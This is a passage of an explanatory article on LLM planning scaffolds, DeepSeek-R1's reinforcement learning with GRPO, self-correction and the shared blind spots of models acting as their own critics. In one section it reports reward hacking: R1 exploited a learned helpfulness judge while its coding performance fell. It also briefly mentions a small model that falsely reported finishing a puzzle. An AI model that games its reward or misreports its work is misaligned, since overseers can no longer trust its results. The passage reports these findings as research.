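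A constant error rate doesn't explain the failures well. If the first error came at about move 40 on average, each move would have a 1 in 40 chance of being wrong, and a model would complete the 31 moves of a five-disk puzzle only 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it far more often. These figures are rough, but they suggest that even the early moves became less reliable when the puzzle was bigger.

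Lawsen's programs show that the models could write the method as code, but not that they could carry it out themselves, because the computer running the program keeps track of the disks. Both sets of results fit a model that can produce the right method but eventually loses track of the disks when carrying it out. In MAP, the Predictor keeps track of the position and the Monitor catches illegal moves before they enter the plan.

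An example in *BeyondBench* (2025) shows how a plan can fail when nothing does those jobs. Qwen3-4B, a small model running without a reasoning chain, attempted the seven-disk puzzle, which needs at least 127 moves. It made 22 correct moves, then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It continued for another 40 moves and reported that it had finished.

### Do newer models still need a scaffold?

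Some newer models score much higher than MAP on PlanBench. With GPT-4, MAP solved 24% of the Logistics problems, which involve moving packages by truck and plane, and 27.4% of Mystery Blocksworld. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on a sample of 50 problems of each type. It solved about 97% of both samples without a scaffold.

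They also built their own scaffold, in which a language model translates the problem into a formal planning language and further calls to the model correct the translation. A conventional planning program then finds the plan.

| PlanBench section | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with scaffold | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
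| Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Obfuscated Deceptive Logistics | 7% | 100% | 98% | 97% |

The scaffold greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but barely changed Gemini 3 Flash's. The two models may have done very different amounts of reasoning before answering, which would explain some of the gap. GPT-5.4's gain is only weak evidence that dividing roles among prompts helps, because the planning program did the searching. On everyday problems such as arranging meetings, the scaffold changed GPT-5.4's results by only a few points, sometimes for the worse.

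PlanBench may have become too easy to show what a scaffold can add. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems across eight kinds of task, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools or scaffold, and a separate program checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

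One model can now produce valid plans of more than 200 steps in a single call, far longer than any MAP produced with GPT-4. It uses much more computation than a conventional planner, and it is clearly weak on some kinds of task. In Rovers, one of the eight kinds tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems, while the best conventional planner for that task solved 34.

Neither La Malfa and colleagues nor Corrêa and colleagues tested MAP's arrangement, in which one model plays every role without an outside planner. A fair test would have Gemini 3.1 Pro play every role in MAP on the 115 problems it failed, and compare the results with those from a single call to Gemini allowed the same number of tokens.

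## One model that proposes and checks in a single chain of text: DeepSeek-R1

MAP's roles share a set of weights but run in separate calls, whereas a reasoning model performs such roles in a single call. A well-documented example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature*, describes how the company trained the model.

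One chain of reasoning from R1's training data looks for a positive integer n that makes a certain sum a whole number. The chain reduces the sum to √(n⁴ + 289), includes a remark that this seems too simple, and rechecks the derivation without finding a mistake. It then tries two factorisations of 289. It rejects 17 × 17, because n would have to be 0, and gets n = 12 from 1 × 289. It puts 12 back into the formula and gets 145, a whole number. In MAP, the Actor would have proposed the factors, the Monitor would have rejected the bad pair and the Orchestrator would have confirmed the result.

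### How the checking grew

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had only been pretrained. The researchers skipped instruction tuning because the solutions people write often leave out reflection and checking.

At each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and for following the required format. It compared the final result with a reference answer for mathematics and ran tests for code. The reward did not depend on whether the model had checked its work.

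During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer. Three experts listed words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and the number of these words in the answers rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

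The word counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because longer answers contain more of most words, and the list includes ordinary words such as "but" and "however". DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at about step 8,200, close to the point where "wait" became common, so the higher limit may explain some of the increase.

A reward for the final answer can teach a model to check its work if answers that include a check are correct more often. Suppose half of the model's answers to a question include a check, and 40% of those are correct, compared with 20% of the rest. The average is 30%, so the answers with a check do ten points better than average, and training makes checks more likely. But the reward doesn't depend on whether a check is accurate, so a false alarm doesn't reduce the reward if the final answer is still right. Training therefore favours checks that help the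 model reach a correct answer, even if some of those checks are wrong.

R1-Zero may also have had examples to imitate, because its pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether this mattered, Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before the first reasoning model. It scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. So reinforcement learning can produce large gains without examples from other reasoning models, though the model had presumably read plenty of examples of people checking their work. Reinforcement learning also gives the model practice in dealing with its own mistakes, which published text can't provide.

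A chain that builds on itself seems to achieve more than many separate attempts. When Guo and colleagues took the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o, its AIME score rose from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 averaged 79.8% with one answer. The two models had very different training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking. R1 also gained from separate attempts, reaching 86.7% with a vote among 64 answers. Its chains sometimes got stuck on a wrong line of reasoning, and a new attempt starts without that earlier reasoning.

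### The critic that GRPO left out

Before R1, the usual method for this kind of training was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The language model is the actor, and a second network, the value network, is the critic. The critic predicts the reward that will follow, based on the question and the answer so far. PPO uses these predictions to calculate an advantage for each token, which measures how much better or worse the result was than the critic predicted. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

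The value network is usually about as large as the language model, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. Its job is also hard, since a reasoning model may later correct whatever it has written so far. DeepSeek left it out and used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the others:

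Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, Aᵢ is its advantage, and std is the standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
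|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. GRPO also limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer, and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

R1-Zero wrote the attempts, a separate program scored them, and simple arithmetic turned the scores into advantages. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) misleadingly explained GRPO by saying that the model "scored its own attempts".

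The group average does part of the critic's job. Before the model has written anything, a perfect value network would predict the average reward for that question, and the average of the four answers is a rough estimate of the same number. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a result that GRPO implicitly computes something like a value. But the training program computes this estimate from new samples each time, and the language model never has to produce it. Sampling and an outside reward therefore replaced the learned critic, rather than the language model learning to do the critic's job.

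The checks in R1's text also act as a critic, but they affect what the model writes next, whereas a value network affects how training changes the weights. In R1-Zero, a single signal trains both the proposals and the checks, which might raise the risk of the wireheading that Byrnes worried about. The outside reward prevents the simplest version, because the model gets no reward for writing "this is correct" unless its answer passes the program's check.

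### Where no program can mark the answer

The outside reward also limits what the method can teach. DeepSeek's reasoning data contained mathematics, code, science and logic questions, all of which a program could mark. The researchers excluded mathematical proofs because they were hard to check. A proof usually ends with the statement given in the question, so comparing its last line with a reference answer would not show whether the proof was correct.

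R1-Zero nearly matched the final R1 on the AIME (77.9% against 79.8%), but it scored only 24.7% against R1's 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests open-ended answers. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of text.

To improve R1 on general requests, DeepSeek added supervised examples and brought back reward models, which are networks trained to score a finished answer. It trained one to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared, and another to score safety, using 106,000 prompts with labelled answers. Both have the same architecture as R1, with an added output for the score, but DeepSeek trained them separately from R1.

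The helpfulness model was easy to exploit. In one training run, the scores it gave R1 kept rising while R1's performance on programming problems fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy a measure without serving its purpose. DeepSeek therefore used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. A mathematics checker can stay reliable over thousands of training steps, but a model trained against a learned judge eventually learns to exploit the judge's errors.

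### Bringing the value network back

DeepSeek also tried using a learned value network to guide a tree search, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did. The search worked to some extent with a value network trained in advance, but the researchers couldn't get the value network and the model generating the text to keep improving each other. A text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the value network had trouble judging unfinished reasoning.

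Other researchers have kept trying because GRPO has a weakness. It gives every token in an answer the same value, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The table below follows an invented answer in which the model makes a wrong step, goes back and ends up correct. It treats each part of the answer as a single step and leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The number λ sets how much PPO relies on the final reward (λ = 1) or on the critic's next estimate (λ = 0).

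| Part of the answer | Critic's estimate of success, before and after | GRPO | PPO, λ = 1 | PPO, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a wrong step | 25%, then 10% | +0.75 | +0.75 | −0.15 |
| Finds the mistake and goes back | 10%, then 70% | +0.75 | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| Finishes correctly | 70%, then success | +0.75 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

GRPO rewards the wrong step as much as the correction. With λ = 0, PPO discourages the wrong step and gives most of the credit to the correction, but only if the critic's estimates are right. With λ = 1, a bad critic does less harm, but PPO still rewards the wrong step.

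The choice of λ matters more when chains are long. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, only 0.6% of the final reward's direct effect reaches a token 100 places earlier (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006), so that token's advantage depends almost entirely on the critic. Guo and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion weights. PPO did much worse than GRPO when λ was 0.95 but nearly as well when λ was 1, as one would expect if the critic was poor.

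*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes an extreme failure called value collapse, in which the value network makes almost the same prediction for every input, so its predictions no longer distinguish good steps from bad ones.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes the collapse to bias in the value network, at the start of training and during it. Engineers often initialise the value network from a reward model, which learns to score finished answers, so its scores for unfinished ones may be far off. According to *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), the proposed remedy first trains the value network on answers from a fixed actor, with λ = 1. It then separates the actor's calculations from the value network's, so that the value network can keep learning from the full final reward.

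More recent methods change what the critic predicts. *TPPO* (2026), from October, adds up one number per token and converts the total into a value. If the value is the probability of success, a total of 0 means 50%, and a token that lowers the total to −1 reduces the probability to 27%. SPPO, another 2026 method that *TPPO* describes, instead treats the whole answer as one action and uses a learned value without judging each token.

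A learned critic should help most when answers are long, a few steps decide whether they succeed, and complete attempts take a lot of time or compute. Software engineering is a plausible case. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning there because testing each attempt took so long, and GRPO needs a group of attempts per question. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* cites evidence from other kinds of reinforcement learning that group averages generally can't replace a critic for assigning credit over time. However, in DeepSeek's own comparison, the critic only helped PPO catch up with GRPO, and it used more compute. A critic also wouldn't have let DeepSeek train on proofs, because it learns to predict a reward that must still come from another source.

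### Several voices, or one voice that checks its work?

Although R1 has no separate critic, its chains can read like an argument between several people. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), from Google and the University of Chicago, propose that this is why the chains work. They collected answers to 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary models built on the same base models. They then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for signs of conversation, such as asking and answering a question, changing perspective or disagreeing.

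After adjusting for length, R1's text was 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to include a question and its answer, and 21.3 points more likely to include a change of perspective. Gemini also estimated how many voices each chain contained, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each voice, and assigned every token to one. In a chain about chemistry it found five voices, including a sceptical one that rechecked assumptions. In a chain about rewriting a sentence it found seven, including one that came up with alternatives, like a generator, and one that objected when they changed the meaning, like a critic.

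Kim and colleagues tested this method on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86), and it assigned 82% of the tokens to the correct speaker when there were two. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show that Gemini would find only one voice in the rough notes of a mathematician who keeps changing her mind.

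The researchers also intervened in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained on R1's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity into thousands of recurring patterns, and picked a pattern that tends to appear with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". The model then attempted 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

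| Change to the surprise pattern | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Strengthened | 54.8% |
| None | 27.1% |
| Suppressed | 23.8% |

Strengthening the pattern doubled the number of puzzles solved. It also increased all four signs of conversation and added nearly six explicit checks per answer. Checking works well on Countdown because a candidate is easy to test and it is useful to try another if the first fails. So the improvement may come from more checking, with or without several voices. Suppressing the pattern made the chains less conversational but lowered the score by only 3.3 points, so most of the model's existing ability didn't depend on it.

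In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown and rewarded only accuracy and format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and questions and disagreements became more common in its chains. They used PPO, so these features can develop with a learned value network as well as without one. By step 120, Gemini identified two personalities in the chains, and the researchers took the word "we" as a sign that the voices recognised each other as a group. The word may not show this, because mathematicians write "we" when working alone, and R1-Zero often used it too.

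Fine-tuning the same model on dialogues before the reinforcement learning helped it learn faster. After 40 steps it solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for a copy fine-tuned on monologues about the same problems. With Llama-3.2-3B the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. But a dialogue is likely to contain more objections and second attempts than a straightforward solution, and these may explain the gain instead of the dialogue format. Testing this would require monologues that contain the same checks and false starts as the dialogues.

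Kim and colleagues argue that the conversation in R1's reasoning isn't merely a matter of style, partly because it becomes more common on harder problems. They are probably right that the checking and backtracking help R1 solve problems. The case for distinct voices is weaker. DeepSeek deliberately gave R1 a conversational style by having people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning, and Guo and colleagues warn readers not to take its vivid way of thinking as a sign of human-like intelligence. A chain can contain both proposals and objections without containing two characters, just as one person can do sums and find her own mistakes.

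## A model judging its own answers

R1 had some training as a critic, because checks that led to right answers earned a reward. Most earlier language models had no such training, but engineers hoped that a prompt would be enough to make a model reread its answer and find its mistakes. MAP's Monitor shows that this can work when the prompt gives exact rules to check. Often, though, nobody has such rules, and engineers can only ask the model whether its answer is right.

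Researchers use the term "intrinsic self-correction" when a model reviews and revises its own answer without special training in self-correction or outside information about whether the answer is correct.

### Early results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used three prompts to have a model answer a question, review its answer, and answer the question again with the review included in the third prompt. The models had up to two rounds of review. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

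| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | After reviews that stop once the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Reviewing made the answers worse in all four rows. The last column shows why some earlier studies had found gains. Their programs compared each answer with the answer key and stopped as soon as the model was right, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one.

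The answer key reveals even more on CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question. If GPT-3.5's first answer was wrong, a program that crossed out each rejected option and guessed among the rest would find the right one within two tries half the time. This would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88%, so the model's reviews of its own answers did very little better than guessing.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. None of the three review prompts the researchers tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 raised accuracy.

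Huang and colleagues also found two unfair comparisons in earlier work. One did not account for the extra model calls that reviewing takes, which could instead be used to generate more answers and take a vote. On GSM8K, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 that used nine responses scored 83.0%, while a simple vote among nine answers scored 88.2%. In another study, the review prompt explained the task better than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and reviewing them lowered the score to 75.1%.

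Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on four tasks for which a conventional program can check any answer. Two were Game of 24, which involves making 24 out of four numbers, and graph colouring, which involves colouring a set of points so that no two connected points match. The others were Blocksworld and its disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld. Either GPT-4 or the program judged the answers, for up to 15 rounds.

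| Task | First answer | GPT-4 as critic | Program as critic, naming the first error | 15 fresh attempts, checked by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct colourings from wrong ones. It accepted 4% of the correct ones and 7% of the wrong ones. It judged 72% of the colourings correctly, but would have scored 76% by rejecting them all, because most were wrong.

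It was a much better critic in Game of 24, where it accepted 79% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, but the final score didn't improve. Only 5 of the 100 first answers were right, so a critic with those error rates would accept about 4 right answers and 10 wrong ones. When the actor is weak, a fairly good critic can approve more wrong answers than right ones.

Stechly and colleagues argued that the content of the criticism made little difference, and that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. Their results for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld support this, since fresh attempts did as well as attempts with feedback. Their Blocksworld results don't fit, because GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when the checker reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when it identified the first error.

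### LLM-Modulo: the model proposes and a program verifies

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a division of labour based on results like these. The language model generates candidate plans, and outside critics decide whether to accept them.

Suppose someone wants a week's holiday on a fixed budget. The language model drafts an itinerary and converts it into a format that the critics can read. One critic is a program that adds up the costs, and another checks that the itinerary includes a variety of attractions. A controller combines the problems they find into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The loop ends when the plan passes every "hard" critic, meaning one that checks a definite requirement. A language model can act as a "soft" critic of matters such as style, but it does not decide whether the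 plan is correct.

This design guarantees that any plan it returns has passed the hard critics, but not that it will find a plan. With VAL, a standard program for checking plans, as the critic, the system solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of Logistics problems. It solved only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where the language model rarely produced an acceptable plan. On a set of travel-planning problems, the best earlier method with GPT-3.5-Turbo had solved 0.7%. LLM-Modulo improved the baseline results about sixfold, but the score was still very low.

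The generator and critic are more separate here than in MAP, because VAL has no learned weights. But their errors may still not be independent. VAL checks a plan against a description of what each action requires and does, and Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model could help write that description. If the model gets a ferry's schedule wrong, the same mistake could appear in both the itinerary and the timetable that the checker uses. Their design requires a human expert to review the description before the checker uses it.

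Kambhampati and colleagues also suggested that self-criticism fails because a language model is retrieving something similar from its training data. If so, they argued, its criticisms can't be expected to be good unless that data includes corrections as well as correct answers. It would then be irrelevant that many problems are easier to check than to solve, which had made people optimistic about self-criticism. Reasoning models have since had extensive training in correcting themselves.

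### What reasoning models changed

According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the problems in a PlanBench test set. Corrêa and colleagues think the earlier conclusion that language models can't plan has been overturned. But they used a separate checker, and without one a user wouldn't know which of a model's plans to trust.

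*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) recommends keeping the outside verifier for this reason and because it can save money. Four rounds of trip planning with o1 cost $535. On another task, the small model GPT-4o-mini reached 97% in a loop with a verifier, which cost $2.48 for up to 50 rounds.

Self-correction has improved too. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that self-critique led to better plans without an outside verifier. The prompt asks the model to check whether each action in the plan is possible in the current state, which is a much more specific task than looking for problems.

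*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test, in which five models reviewed their own answers. One of the tasks was SAT, in which the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions.

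| Model and test | First answer | After review | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

GPT-4 rejected 96% of the correct graph colourings, whereas these models almost never abandoned a correct SAT solution. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro did change its answers, correcting about one in ten but making nearly as many correct answers wrong, so its revised answers were hardly more reliable than its first ones.

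Stav and colleagues didn't compare reviewing with a fresh attempt, the comparison Huang and colleagues had asked for, so part of the gain on SAT may come from trying again. But a fresh attempt would probably have turned some of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct solutions into wrong ones, which the review never did. The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is therefore out of date as a general claim. Their explanation, that reviewing helps when the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one, has lasted better.

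A reasoning model may also gain little from judging its finished answer, because it already checks its work while answering. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 and 73% of those from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. When Qwen3 or a DeepSeek model judged its own finished answers in a new call, the extra check added almost nothing.

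### Why shared blind spots matter

A system that uses one model as both actor and critic mainly loses the independence of their errors. A critic whose mistakes are unrelated to the actor's will catch most of the actor's mistakes, but a critic that has learned the same falsehood as the actor will approve it.

Suppose an actor gets 20% of its answers wrong. The table compares two critics, both of which accept all the correct answers.

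| | Critic with different blind spots | Critic with mostly the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the actor's errors it misses | 20% | 80% |
| Answers that are wrong and undetected | 4% | 16% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 95% | 83% |
| Critic's overall accuracy | 96% | 84% |

The actor gets 20% of its answers wrong. The first critic misses 20% of those errors, so 4% of all answers are undetected errors (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The second critic misses 80% of them, so the figure is 16% (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). The second critic's overall accuracy is 84%, only four points above the 80% that a critic would score by accepting every answer.

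Lu and colleagues use a better measure, which they call verifier gain. It is the share of answers accepted by the critic that are right, minus the actor's own accuracy. The first critic has a gain of 15 points and the second a gain of 3. The gain is roughly how much accuracy would improve if the actor kept trying until the critic accepted an answer.

Adding more critics helps only if they are independent. A second critic that missed 20% of the remaining errors would reduce the undetected share from 4% to 0.8%. A second copy of the same critic, with the same blind spots, could leave it close to 4%.

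Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested whether models have the same blind spots when judging answers as when writing them. Six small models that can read images answered questions about medical scans. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six in a new call, without being told which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

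A model might accept its own wrong answers because it accepts nearly everything, or because its mistakes are unusually plausible. After adjusting for both, Jin and colleagues found that every model was still more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. A model that would accept half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

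Using a separate call did not remove the problem. Hiding the first answer and having the model solve the question again did not remove it either, because in 79% of cases it made the same error or a compatible one. When Jin and colleagues used the verdicts as feedback over five rounds, at most 6% of the initially wrong answers ended up right.

They did find a partial remedy that uses the same weights. Suppose the model accepts "left lung" as the answer but says "right lung" when it solves the question afresh. The system then calls the model again with the scan and a neutral question about which lung contains the shadow, but without either earlier answer. It keeps the original answer only if the model's new observation supports it. This procedure accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the best method that only hid the first answer. But it depends on the model producing a rival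 answer, so it helps little when the model makes the same mistake twice.

Self-checking probably works worse on medical images than on general ones. Jin and colleagues found that five of the six models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general images. All six models are far smaller than the leading ones.

### Is a different model a better critic?

One remedy is to have another model act as the critic. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 models of up to 72 billion weights. Critics helped most when they came from a different family than the model that wrote the answers, less when they came from the same family, and least when they judged their own answers. Critics accepted wrong answers more often when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were judging.

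Reasoning training widened the difference by making the Qwen models better at judging answers from other model families but more likely to accept their own mistakes. A strong reasoning model can therefore be nearly useless for checking its own answers, even if it judges other models' answers well.

Models from two different companies may still have learned from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices, and 42% across 349 models on another, compared with 13% for random choices.

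Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and the answer key may occasionally be wrong. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more than others did. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for these factors. When they used one model's answers as the answer key, this inflated the scores of models less accurate than that one, particularly those from the same company.

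A stronger critic can still catch more errors than a weaker one, even if its mistakes are more like the actor's, because it makes fewer of them. Suppose a weak critic gets 60% of the actor's missed questions wrong and repeats the actor's answer in half of those cases. It would approve 30% of the actor's errors. A stronger critic that gets 40% of the same questions wrong and repeats the actor's answer in 60% of those cases would approve 24%. Using a different model as the critic helps, but it provides less independence than one would expect from the number of companies on the market.

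Models can also be biased towards their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, reported that models can recognise their own text and tend to prefer it. Later researchers pointed out that a model may prefer its own answer because the answer really is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two cases:

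Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Acc is how often the judge's own answer should win. LSP is how often the judge chooses its own answer when that answer should win, and ILSP is how often it does so when that answer should lose. Suppose a judge's answer should win 70% of comparisons, and the judge chooses it in 90% of those and in 40% of the rest. The bias is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.05, or only five percentage points, even though the judge wrongly chooses its own answer in 40% of the comparisons it should lose.

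*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of the self-preference of stronger models was justified, because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference, where the judge favours its own worse answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge had itself answered badly, and reasoning at length before the verdict reduced it. This seems to be another effect of shared blind spots more than a bias towards the model's own work, since a judge that wrongly works out the answer as 17 will prefer a response that ends in 17.

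Style or familiarity may still influence a judge's scores. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behaved similarly, and others that link the preference to the probability the judge assigns to the text. Rewriting an answer in a different style might reduce this bias, but it wouldn't help the judge detect a wrong answer that it would also give.

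### When checking is easier than producing

A shared critic can still be useful, because a model can sometimes recognise a good answer that it couldn't reliably produce. Researchers call this the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes three versions of it. A person may fail to recall a name but pick it out of a list. A problem such as a sudoku may take a long search to solve but only a few steps to check. And a model may prefer a better writer's prose without being able to match it.

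The second version has the best support. Lu and colleagues found the largest verifier gains on sudoku, SAT and mathematics problems. Gains were smaller on questions that depend on knowledge, where the critic needs much the same facts as the actor. They were also small on matrix multiplication, even though it is pure calculation, because the model has no obvious shortcut for checking the result. A check therefore helps most when it uses a different and easier route to the answer. If the critic has to solve the whole problem again, it will tend to make the same mistakes.

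Some evidence suggests that one set of weights can hold the ability to judge answers without the ability to produce them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports on language models trained to judge Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The models learned to recognise such routes accurately without becoming able to generate them. Because they were trained for this task, the result does not show that an ordinary model will be able to judge answers it cannot produce.

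Mathematical proofs are a harder test, because no simple program can mark them. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent competition problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours on the project and marked 1,860 steps. The researchers then had 29 models mark the same steps. The published averages imply roughly the following rates, assuming that each model leaned towards accepting steps, as the weaker ones did.

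| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |

The 2023 version of GPT-4 too often rejected correct colourings, while GPT-4.1 approved almost every step it read. GPT-5 was far better than either, but it missed up to a fifth of the wrong steps.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 4 completely correct solutions out of 72. When it judged whole solutions, its accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect ones, was 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was better at judging than producing because a model has to get every step right to write a correct proof but only has to find one mistake to reject a bad one.

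The gap may narrow as the actor improves, because a capable model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that reasoning models had trouble detecting the errors of strong generators, even though they were better than ordinary models at catching errors on easier problems. Suppose an actor's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, but the share of those errors its critic misses rises from 20% to 60%. Undetected errors then fall only from 4% to 3% of all answers.

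## Training one set of weights as both actor and critic

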